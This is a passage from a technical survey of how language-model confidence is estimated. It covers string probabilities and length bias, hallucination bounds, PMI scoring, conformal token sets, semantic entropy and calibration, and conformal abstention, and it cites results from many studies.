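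The spread of probability across answers does not reliably reflect how many good answers there are. Lovering and colleagues tested a version of this with prompts that state the odds. In one, someone draws blindly from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the colour. The right probability for red is 99/197, or 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. The twelve models in the study were generally poorly calibrated to the stated numbers and often followed simple patterns instead: GPT-4o-mini tended to choose the first colour in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B the second. A high probability on one continuation is therefore weak evidence that the alternatives are wrong.

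A low probability is weak evidence too. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, studied how a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, completes a sentence about what a computer is not. The model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055, even though "a computer is not an airplane" is true. Many other words would have fit just as well. When the sentence was about what a computer is, "airplane" got 0.00003, about 170 times less. Comparing the two probabilities is informative, even though neither is usable as a confidence.

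### Length

String probability shrinks with length. If every token has probability 0.95, a twenty-token answer has probability 0.36 and a sixty-token answer has probability 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore accept the shorter answer and reject the longer one, even though the token probabilities are the same in both.

This bias has an absurd consequence in machine translation. Translation programs normally look for the most probable output with beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step and so can miss the most probable one. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that always finds it. Adding a token can never raise a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation that is less probable than the best complete one found so far, along with all its continuations.

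They ran this search on 2,169 sentences, translating from English to German. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was the empty string, which contains only the end marker. This was almost always true for sentences of more than 40 tokens. Beam search scored 30.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while the exact search scored 2.1. Beam search worked well only because it failed to find the most probable translation. A larger model, tuned for a translation competition, still ranked the empty string first for 25.8% of sentences.

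A model's most probable string can be a very untypical output. Suppose a model gives each token of a good twenty-token translation a probability of 0.7, so the whole string has a probability of about 0.0008. If the same model wrongly stops before the first word one time in a thousand, the empty string is more probable than the good translation, even though someone sampling from the model would see it only about once in a thousand samples.

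The usual fix is to divide the logarithm of the string probability by the number of tokens. Exponentiating this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the twenty-token and sixty-token answers above both score 0.95. In an experiment on 48% of the test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne found that this fix raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 and made the translations about the right length. Ordinary beam search without the fix still scored slightly higher, at 37.0, and they concluded that averaging does not correct the underlying fault in the model.

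For factual answers, averaging has a more serious drawback, because the whole error is often in a single token. If the model answers "Canberra" with a probability of 0.8 for the word and 0.9 for the end marker, the geometric mean is 0.85. Suppose a twenty-token sentence names Sydney instead, with a probability of 0.10 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the other nineteen tokens. Its geometric mean is 0.88. The correct answer has the higher string probability, 0.72 against 0.08, but averaging ranks it below the wrong one because the nineteen predictable tokens outweigh the improbable one. In tests by Ren and colleagues on TruthfulQA, adjusting PaLM-2's string probability for length improved its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones only to about chance.

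### Predicting text and judging truth

Even if a string's probability were perfectly corrected for alternative wordings and length, it would still measure how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference with a sentence that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a program composes whole sentences of this kind, with names, places and meals in realistic proportions, almost all of them will be false.

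A language model can have calibrated token probabilities and still write mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it and is naturally calibrated at the token level. Because any fact can be worded in many ways, they define calibration over pieces of information instead. If a model is calibrated in this sense, the claims it generates with probability z each make up, on average, about a fraction z of naturally occurring text.

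They then proved that a model calibrated in this sense must state falsehoods at a certain rate if the facts follow no learnable pattern. The proof starts from Alan Turing's estimator, which approximates the chance that the next item will be new by the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample. If half of all lunch reports in the training data occur once, then about half of future lunch reports will be new, and a calibrated model must reserve about half of its probability for reports that were not in the training data. The model cannot distinguish the true reports among these from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to them.

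Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, a calibrated model must be wrong on at least 18% of such questions. With the same s and 10,000 examples, the third term is about 90 percentage points, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative.

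The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when there are several. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without an assumption about how regular the probabilities of facts are, the error term in Kalai and Vempala's earlier result grows with the size of the training corpus until the bound is uninformative.

Neither result makes false answers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents anything, although it predicts text badly.

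The theorems also undermine string probability less than they may seem to. A calibrated model that does not know someone's birthday should spread its probability over all the dates, with about 0.3% on each, so any sensible threshold would catch the guess. Widely repeated falsehoods are harder to catch. If 70% of the passages that answer some question repeat a myth, the best predictor of those passages gives the myth a probability of 0.7. That probability accurately predicts the text but is a poor guide to whether the answer is true, and adding up the probabilities of different wordings does not correct this. Kalai and colleagues treat such copied errors as a separate cause of hallucination, one that post-training can partly reduce.

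### Dividing out how common a phrase is

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for unusual wording that needs no list of synonyms. It compares two probabilities of the same string:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | domain prompt)

The domain prompt is a short text that fits the task but omits the question, such as "? the answer is:". Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after the domain prompt, and call the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.01 after the question about submerging oneself and 0.001 after the domain prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.002 and 0.00001. The ratios are 10 and 200, so "whirlpool bath" scores higher although "puddle" is the more probable string.

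These are some of the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Test | String probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
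| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

With this model, PMI was best or tied for best on ten of sixteen test sets. It trailed furthest on HellaSwag, where averaging per token scored almost 24 points higher. GPT-2, an older language model, wrote the wrong options for that test, and Holtzman and colleagues found that many are on topic but odd even when read alone. The task is then largely to spot unnatural text, and PMI divides out the evidence that a string is unnatural.

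To check that competition between wordings explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues swapped the prompts and answers in COPA. The options in one item are that a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. In the original version, the model scores each option, and changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the right answer from about −16 to −20. In the flipped version, each option becomes the prompt and the model scores one fixed string, the statement that the bar closed, so no wordings compete. The same change then left the score at about −12.

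That is good evidence that the competition exists. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that it lowers accuracy much. If it did, removing it should raise accuracy, but accuracy rose for only four of the eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest. Flipping also makes the sentences less natural, which may hide part of the benefit of removing the competition.

### How much the competition costs

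Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out when competition between wordings can change a model's choice. Unlisted synonyms can hold at most the probability that the listed options leave over. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, it cannot reverse their order, however it is divided. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total would be only 0.45. In a *Middlemarch* question that lists only "George Eliot", at 0.25, and "Jane Austen", at 0.30, the remainder is 0.45 and the gap 0.05, so unlisted wordings can change which answer ranks first.

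Showing the model the answer options is a simple way to reduce the probability it gives to other strings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and part of MMLU. With lettered options and one solved example in the prompt, every model put nearly all of its probability on the options. With two solved examples, competition among wordings could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' answers.

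Prompts that put more probability on the answer options did not always improve accuracy. They did for two strong instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, but they lowered accuracy for OPT 30B and for curie, a smaller GPT-3 model. For both of these, the rank correlation between probability on the options and accuracy was −0.84 on MMLU. PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strong models when the prompt included them. It also creates competition between questions, because an answer that suits many questions has a high probability after the domain prompt, which lowers its score even where it is right.

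Listing the options easily removes surface form competition on multiple-choice tests, where it often isn't what limits the model. Free-form questions have no options to list, so this remedy is unavailable where the number of possible wordings is largest. PMI is a poor substitute because the ratio can exceed 1 and need not match the probability that an answer is right, although it may still be useful for ranking.

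### Prediction sets for the next token

Nobody can list every possible answer, but a program can list every possible next token. Many text generators already narrow the choice at each step. Nucleus sampling takes the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level p, often 0.9, and draws the next token from that set. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, asked whether a 0.9 set really contains the word that a human writer used 90% of the time, and how to correct it if not. They adapted split conformal prediction:

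1. Run the model over human-written text and record its probabilities for the next token at every position.
2. At each position, add up the probabilities from the most likely token down to the one the writer used. This sum is the nonconformity score.
3. Sort the positions into ten equal groups by entropy, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread over tokens, and compute a conformal threshold for each group.
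4. While generating text, measure the entropy at each step and use the threshold of the matching group in place of p.

The tests used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, with almost 246,000 positions, and versions of OPT, an open model family, with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The models were overconfident, because 90% coverage required a threshold above 0.9. The problem was worst where entropy was lowest and the model seemed surest, and it was slightly worse in larger models. Correcting it hardly changed the quality of the text. The corrected method scored 0.933 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, and ordinary nucleus sampling scored 0.920. On a second measure, they scored 0.840 and 0.843 respectively.

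The tokens in a sentence are not exchangeable, so the conformal theorem does not apply to a calibration set of consecutive tokens. As a check, Ravfogel and colleagues recalibrated with one random token per sentence, which nearly satisfies the assumption, and got similar thresholds.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, objected that positions with equal entropy may have nothing else in common. Their method calibrates on similar contexts instead. It first runs the model over reference texts and stores, for each position, the nonconformity score and the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that represents the context. At each step of generation, it finds the 100 stored states nearest to the current one and gives each the weight w = exp(−d²/τ), where d is the distance and τ a tuned constant. The threshold q is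 the smallest value for which

(total weight of neighbours with scores up to q) / (1 + total weight of all neighbours) ≥ 1 − α.

For a 90% target, the weights must add up to at least 9. If the stored contexts are too far away to reach that total, no threshold is high enough and the set includes the whole vocabulary.

The guarantee is weaker than the usual one. Coverage is at least 1 − α minus a penalty, which is the weighted average difference between the distributions of the stored examples and that of the new token. Ulmer and colleagues say this penalty is hard to estimate or bound, so the formula gives no usable number. They also acknowledge that their weights depend on the data, which the original proof does not allow.

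They compared the methods on web text, with an OPT model of 350 million parameters, and on translation from German to English, with a model called M2M100. The target was 90%, and set size is a share of the vocabulary:

| Method | Web text: coverage | Web text: set size | Translation: coverage | Translation: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 89.1% | 5% | 92.1% | 48% |
| Entropy groups | 99.1% | 90% | 99.5% | 94% |
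| Nearest neighbours | 94.3% | 17% | 83.3% | 17% |

Calibrating by entropy group produced sets so large that they were almost useless. The nearest-neighbour sets were much smaller, but they missed the coverage target in translation. On web text, uncalibrated nucleus sampling came close to 90% coverage with the smallest sets, though its coverage was less even. When Ulmer and colleagues grouped the sets by size, coverage in the worst group was 71% for nucleus sampling and 80% for nearest neighbours. In translation, the figures were 25% and 60%. Text quality was again almost the same for all three methods.

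### From tokens to whole answers

Suppose an answer has twenty tokens and each token's prediction set contains the reference token 90% of the time. If the misses are independent, all twenty sets contain their reference tokens with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the misses are dependent, that probability can be anywhere from 0, when every answer has exactly two misses, to 90%, when all the misses fall in one answer in ten. To guarantee that 90% of whole answers are covered however the misses are distributed, the miss rate per token must be at most 0.5%, since twenty chances of 0.5% add up to 10%, and sets with 99.5% coverage would be very large.

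Token-level prediction sets would permit an enormous number of answers. Even with five candidates at each of twenty positions, there are 5²⁰ possible strings, or about 95 trillion. The coverage guarantee applies only to the reference wording, so a correct paraphrase does not count toward coverage. The guarantee also does not exclude false answers made of permitted tokens, since the set after "The capital of Australia is" may well contain both "Canberra" and "Sydney".

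Coverage per token is undefined when the model writes freely. Ulmer and colleagues measured it by feeding the model the reference text up to each position. But once the model chooses a different word, the reference no longer has a next word to compare with.

### Which interfaces return token probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read its token probabilities. Some commercial interfaces don't provide them, and those that do usually return their logarithms, called logprobs, for the text the model has just written and for a few alternatives at each position.

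In September 2026, OpenAI's developer reference still listed logprobs for output text as an option, but users have found gaps. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer got 20 alternatives per token from GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, but had trouble with the same request to GPT-5.4-mini. According to another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, logprobs are unavailable for reasoning output, and GPT-5.1 returned an empty list when a developer required a reply in a fixed data format.

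Google has provided token log-probabilities (logprobs) for Gemini only intermittently. In spring 2025, Thelwall and Yang noted in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) that Gemini did not provide them. That July, Dong announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025). In October, users in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* found that requests for logprobs from Gemini 2.5 had stopped working without notice. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro supplied logprobs for a time, then began to return an error message that the model does not support them. By August 2026, the user who started *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* could again get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash,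 but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

The results of these user tests may not hold for later models, and given this history, a trial request is a better guide than the documentation. Repeated sampling needs no token probabilities and estimates the sum over strings directly, but not very precisely. With 20 replies to the *Middlemarch* question, the estimate of George Eliot's 60% share would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

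## Semantic entropy: measuring uncertainty over meanings

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled replies to the same question differ in meaning. It is zero when all the replies mean the same thing, whatever their wording, and it rises as they spread over more meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The best-known version is from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It needs no labelled examples and works with any model that can answer the same question several times.

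### From sampled answers to a score

The method has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Sort them into groups that share a meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then divide by the overall total so that the groups' probabilities sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If P(c | x) is the probability of group c for question x, the entropy is

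SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · ln P(c | x), with the sum running over all groups c.

Step 2 puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so these answers belong in different groups. The program takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if it finds no match.

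A second language model judges entailment. It receives the question along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim that could entail another. Kuhn and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. When they checked 300 of its groupings by hand, 92.7% of those from one test set and 95.5% of those from another were correct. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for most of their experiments.

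The *Middlemarch* question from the previous section can serve as an example. Suppose that the last 0.10 of probability belongs to a single reply, "Charlotte Brontë":

| Reply | String probability | Probability of its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "George Eliot" | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "It was George Eliot" | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "Mary Ann Evans" | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| "Jane Austen" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Charlotte Brontë" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

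The entropy over the three meanings is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. The entropy over the five strings is about 1.54. The difference is uncertainty about wording alone, and it equals the probability of naming George Eliot, 0.6, times the entropy among the three ways of naming her, 1.08. If the five replies had named five different novelists with the same probabilities, the semantic entropy would rise to 1.54 but the string entropy would not change, so string entropy does not distinguish a model that varies its phrasing from one that is guessing.

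Kuhn and colleagues estimated the entropy by averaging −ln P over the groups they found, which weights every group equally and would give 1.34 in this example. Farquhar and colleagues instead weighted each group by its probability, as in the formula above. They also replaced each string probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that an answer's length does not reduce its weight.

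Farquhar and colleagues also proposed a version that needs no token probabilities. It estimates P(c | x) as the share of sampled answers that fall in group c. If six of ten replies name Eliot, three Austen and one Brontë, the entropy is again 0.90. Another ten replies could easily split seven to three (entropy 0.61) or five, three and two (1.03). A meaning with a probability of 0.1 is missing from ten samples 35% of the time.

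### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the score on OPT models, using about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and about 8,000 questions about supplied passages from CoQA. With ten samples per question, the 30-billion-parameter model's answers had an average of 3.89 different meanings for the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 for those it got right.

The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one (random ranking gives 0.5). Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The number of groups, used as the score instead, reached 0.79 and 0.66.

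Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model is sampled again. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths problems. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered in one sentence. They were not given source passages, because with them they made too few mistakes to study. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more at low temperature, which GPT-4 marked as right or wrong.

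These are the averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| String entropy, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The count-based version did about as well as the full one. Semantic entropy scored a steady 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. The trained classifier did worse when its training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it has no training stage.

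A further test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. Farquhar and colleagues scored individual claims rather than whole biographies, since two biographies can differ simply because one covers a person's family and the other their career. A model split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false, and wrote six questions for each claim to answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This score ranked the claims better overall than asking GPT-4 whether each was true, although a version of P(True) was slightly more accurate once the system withheld more than 20% of the claims.

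### Later comparisons

Semantic entropy's lead over simpler scores has shrunk in later tests. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared 16 scores on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. It rated each score on a scale where 0 means withholding answers at random and 1 means withholding all the wrong ones first. On 539 questions with a single right answer, semantic entropy got 0.589 and plain string probability got 0.580. Semantic density, which measures how close in meaning the sampled answers are instead of sorting them into groups, did best at 0.644. Asking the model to state its confidence in words got 0.611.

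Answer length may explain part of the change. Grouping helps most when answers are full sentences that could be worded many ways, as in the *Nature* experiments. When the answer is a name, there is little to group. On TriviaQA, where most reference answers are a word or a short phrase, *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 for plain probability across six models. The paper's own method, which groups tokens of similar meaning within a single reply, reached 0.88 to 0.90. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) reports that a score computed only from token probabilities outperformed existing methods on several sets of free-form questions.

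The performance of semantic entropy also depends heavily on the benchmark. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) found that, for the small model Llama-3.2-1B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.54, close to chance, on another.

### Semantic calibration

Semantic entropy was designed to rank answers. Whether the probabilities of the meanings are themselves accurate is a separate question, which Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple took up in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They start with a function that assigns every possible answer to a class, such as all the answers that mean "Paris". The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most likely class, which is 0.6 in the *Middlemarch* example. The model is semantically calibrated if

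P(the most likely meaning is right | semantic confidence = c) = c, for every level of confidence c.

Pre-training does not optimize for this directly, since its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation, in which some steps are better supported than others.

The first step is a theorem that links calibration to loss. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of its average loss that depends on this split is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Scaling down the probability of every string in the top class until they total 60%, and scaling up the rest, reduces this to 0.673. Whenever a model is miscalibrated, some adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved the converse, that no such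 adjustment lowers the loss of a calibrated model.

The second step is an assumption that pre-training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption.

The third step is to show when a model can make this adjustment easily. To make "Paris" answers less likely, the model must change its probabilities from the first token on, based on the answer each opening is likely to lead to. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that this takes little additional computation if the model can already predict, at each token, how likely its answer is to end up in the top class. Because this prediction is about the model's own output, it does not require information about the right answer.

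This led to three predictions. Base models that answer immediately, in a few words or a sentence, should be calibrated. Models post-trained with reinforcement learning or on human preferences may not be calibrated, because that training uses a different objective. Models that reason step by step may not be either, because they usually cannot predict their final answer before reasoning.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (They call the Google models Gemini, but the models they list are from the open Gemma family.) The questions came from two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They sampled 50 replies to each question, and used another language model to extract or group the answers when these were factual or written as full sentences.

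Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, including models with less than a billion parameters. Answering in full sentences made little difference, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

Base models using step-by-step reasoning were underconfident on maths. On the easier problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples because many chains of reasoning went wrong in different ways. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

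Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen models to predict, from a maths question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted this distribution well. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the pattern across models, because post-training and reasoning change many things at once. However, the experiment covers only one model family and one set of questions, and the second step of the argument remains unproved.

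These findings show that a base model's token probabilities can add up to an accurate confidence in a meaning even when the probability of any single string is far too low. The error then comes from using one string's probability as the confidence in the answer, not from the token probabilities themselves. But most people use post-trained models, many of which reason before they answer, and the findings don't establish this for them.

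Researchers have proposed two kinds of repair. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the post-training itself by rewarding replies for a combination of correctness and agreement with the model's other replies.

Small samples introduce additional error. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes the true probability of the most likely meaning from estimates based on a limited number of replies. The share of replies in the largest group tends to overstate that probability. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group contains on average 62% of the replies in a sample of ten and 56% in a sample of fifty.

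### Consistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Farquhar and colleagues excluded such errors from their claims, and Farquhar said in a University of Oxford announcement (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Widely repeated myths are a likely source of these errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model makes consistently. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer and that answer was wrong. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when none of the errors in the test were self-consistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when all of them were.

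The low figures follow almost directly from the definition, since correct answers cannot have lower entropy than errors whose samples all agree. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, so asking a model to judge its own answers only partly solves the problem. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, checking whether samples agree will catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

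Some of these errors might show up at a different sampling temperature. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, which makes a model's replies more alike than at 1. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. Fifteen samples then all give the first answer about 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1.

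Comparing different models is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues combined two classifiers, one trained on the first model's internal state and the other on a second model's internal state as it processed the first model's answer. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions. Unlike semantic entropy, this method requires labelled examples.

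### Grouping, ambiguity and cost

Grouping can separate answers that agree or combine answers that differ. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put the answers in separate groups and treated a correct answer as a likely confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives a similar case: "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but the method counts them as different answers. Looser grouping rules may instead merge a right answer with a vague or slightly wrong one.

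Long answers make the problem worse because they rarely match in every detail. If all ten samples fall into separate groups, the count-based score is always ln 10, or 2.30. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) notes that the score then cannot distinguish between questions, and proposes measuring how similar the groups are.

Disagreement between samples does not always mean that the model lacks knowledge. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, gives the example of the capital of South Africa, which has three valid answers depending on the branch of government. A model that names each city a third of the time has a semantic entropy of 1.10, the same as a model guessing among three wrong cities. The first question calls for clarification and the second for abstention, but the score is identical. (Azizi's own method tries to separate the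 two when it builds prediction sets.)

*Why Don't You Know?* tested this by rewriting its questions. When any of several answers was acceptable, the rating of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and all the other scores performed worse too. More surprisingly, making questions ambiguous by removing details needed to answer them generally lowered the measured uncertainty, as would happen if a model settled on one reading. These scores can therefore fail to distinguish ambiguity from a lack of knowledge, or fail to detect the ambiguity at all.

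One way to investigate the source of a model's uncertainty is to clarify the question and sample again. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced uncertainty most for questions labelled ambiguous and least for those where the model lacked knowledge.

Drawing ten samples requires generating ten extra replies and comparing up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions. The comparisons take little compute when a small model makes them, so most of the compute goes to generating the replies, particularly if each includes a long chain of reasoning. In a University of Oxford article, Gal, senior author on the *Nature* paper, called the extra compute "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. It is reasonable for a medical question, but less reasonable for a high-volume service if string probability ranks the answers almost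 as well.

### A ranking without a threshold

A semantic entropy of 0.90 does not correspond to a fixed error rate. Answers with that score might be wrong 10% of the time for one model and 50% for another, depending on the questions and how often the model repeats its mistakes. Semantic entropy can also rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. On the benchmark where it had an AUROC of 0.77, *The Origins of Stochasticity* reports a calibration error of 45 percentage points.

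Even if a model's probabilities over meanings were perfectly calibrated, entropy would not always give the best order for abstaining. For example, a model might split evenly between two answers to one question, and on another give one answer a probability of 0.7 and thirty others 0.01 each. The semantic entropies are 0.69 and 1.63, so a system that abstains on high entropy would withhold its answer to the second question first, even though that answer is right 70% of the time and its answer to the first only 50%. Chow's rule, which uses the probability of the top answer, would withhold the answer to the first question first.

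The published evaluations do not establish which threshold to use. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, and the other main measure in the *Nature* study averages accuracy over every possible share of questions answered. Both can show that withholding high-entropy answers tends to improve accuracy, but neither gives the threshold for a developer who wants at most 5% of the released answers to be wrong. To find it, the developer needs questions with known answers and a rule, such as those of conformal abstention, that accounts for chance variation in which questions were sampled.

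## Conformal abstention: when to say "I don't know"

A system that answers only when it is likely to be right needs a score that ranks its answers and a threshold below which it abstains. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, supplies both. The score counts how many of the model's other replies agree with the answer it is about to give. The method uses questions with known answers to set a threshold that limits how often, on average, the system gives a wrong answer. This limit holds even if the score is useless, though the system may then have to abstain most of the time.

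### Counting the replies that agree

In the tested version, the model first answers at temperature zero, picking the most probable token at every step. The user sees this answer unless the system abstains. The model then writes ten more replies at temperature 0.9, and the score g(x) for question x is the number of these that match the first answer.

The model itself judges whether replies match, in one of two ways. For the *match count*, it rates the similarity of the first answer to each other reply from 0 to 10, and a rating above a set level counts as a match. For the *expected match count*, a single prompt lists all ten replies and asks how many mean the same as the first answer. If the model gives probability q(i) to the number i, the score is

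g(x) = Σ i · q(i), with the sum running from i = 1 to i = 10.

The expected match count takes one call instead of ten and can have any value between 0 and 10, but it needs token probabilities. Its prompt also includes an instruction not to count generic answers, presumably because ten replies of "It depends" would otherwise look like strong agreement.

Both prompts include the question, so the judge can treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the same answer when someone asked only for the year. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also suggest a broader kind of match, in which "London" and "Paris" match as responses to "Tell me a European capital" because they are equally correct. Their prompts don't ask for this, and a judge would already need to know the subject to recognise equally correct answers.

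An agreement count measures support for one answer, while semantic entropy measures the spread across all answers. The two can therefore rank questions differently. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and many rare answers otherwise, about seven of the ten replies match. If it splits evenly between two answers, about five match. The count ranks the first question as safer, but semantic entropy does not. Neither measure can detect errors that the model makes consistently.

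### Conformal risk control

For a threshold λ, the system answers if g(x) ≥ λ and otherwise says "I don't know". The loss is 1 if the system answers incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, so the average loss is the joint error rate. A system that always abstains has zero loss, so the aim is to maximize the answer rate by finding the lowest threshold that keeps the joint error rate at or below a target α.

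Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, a generalisation of split conformal prediction that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. Let L(λ) be the share of the n calibration questions on which the system would give a wrong answer at threshold λ. The procedure chooses the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · L(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

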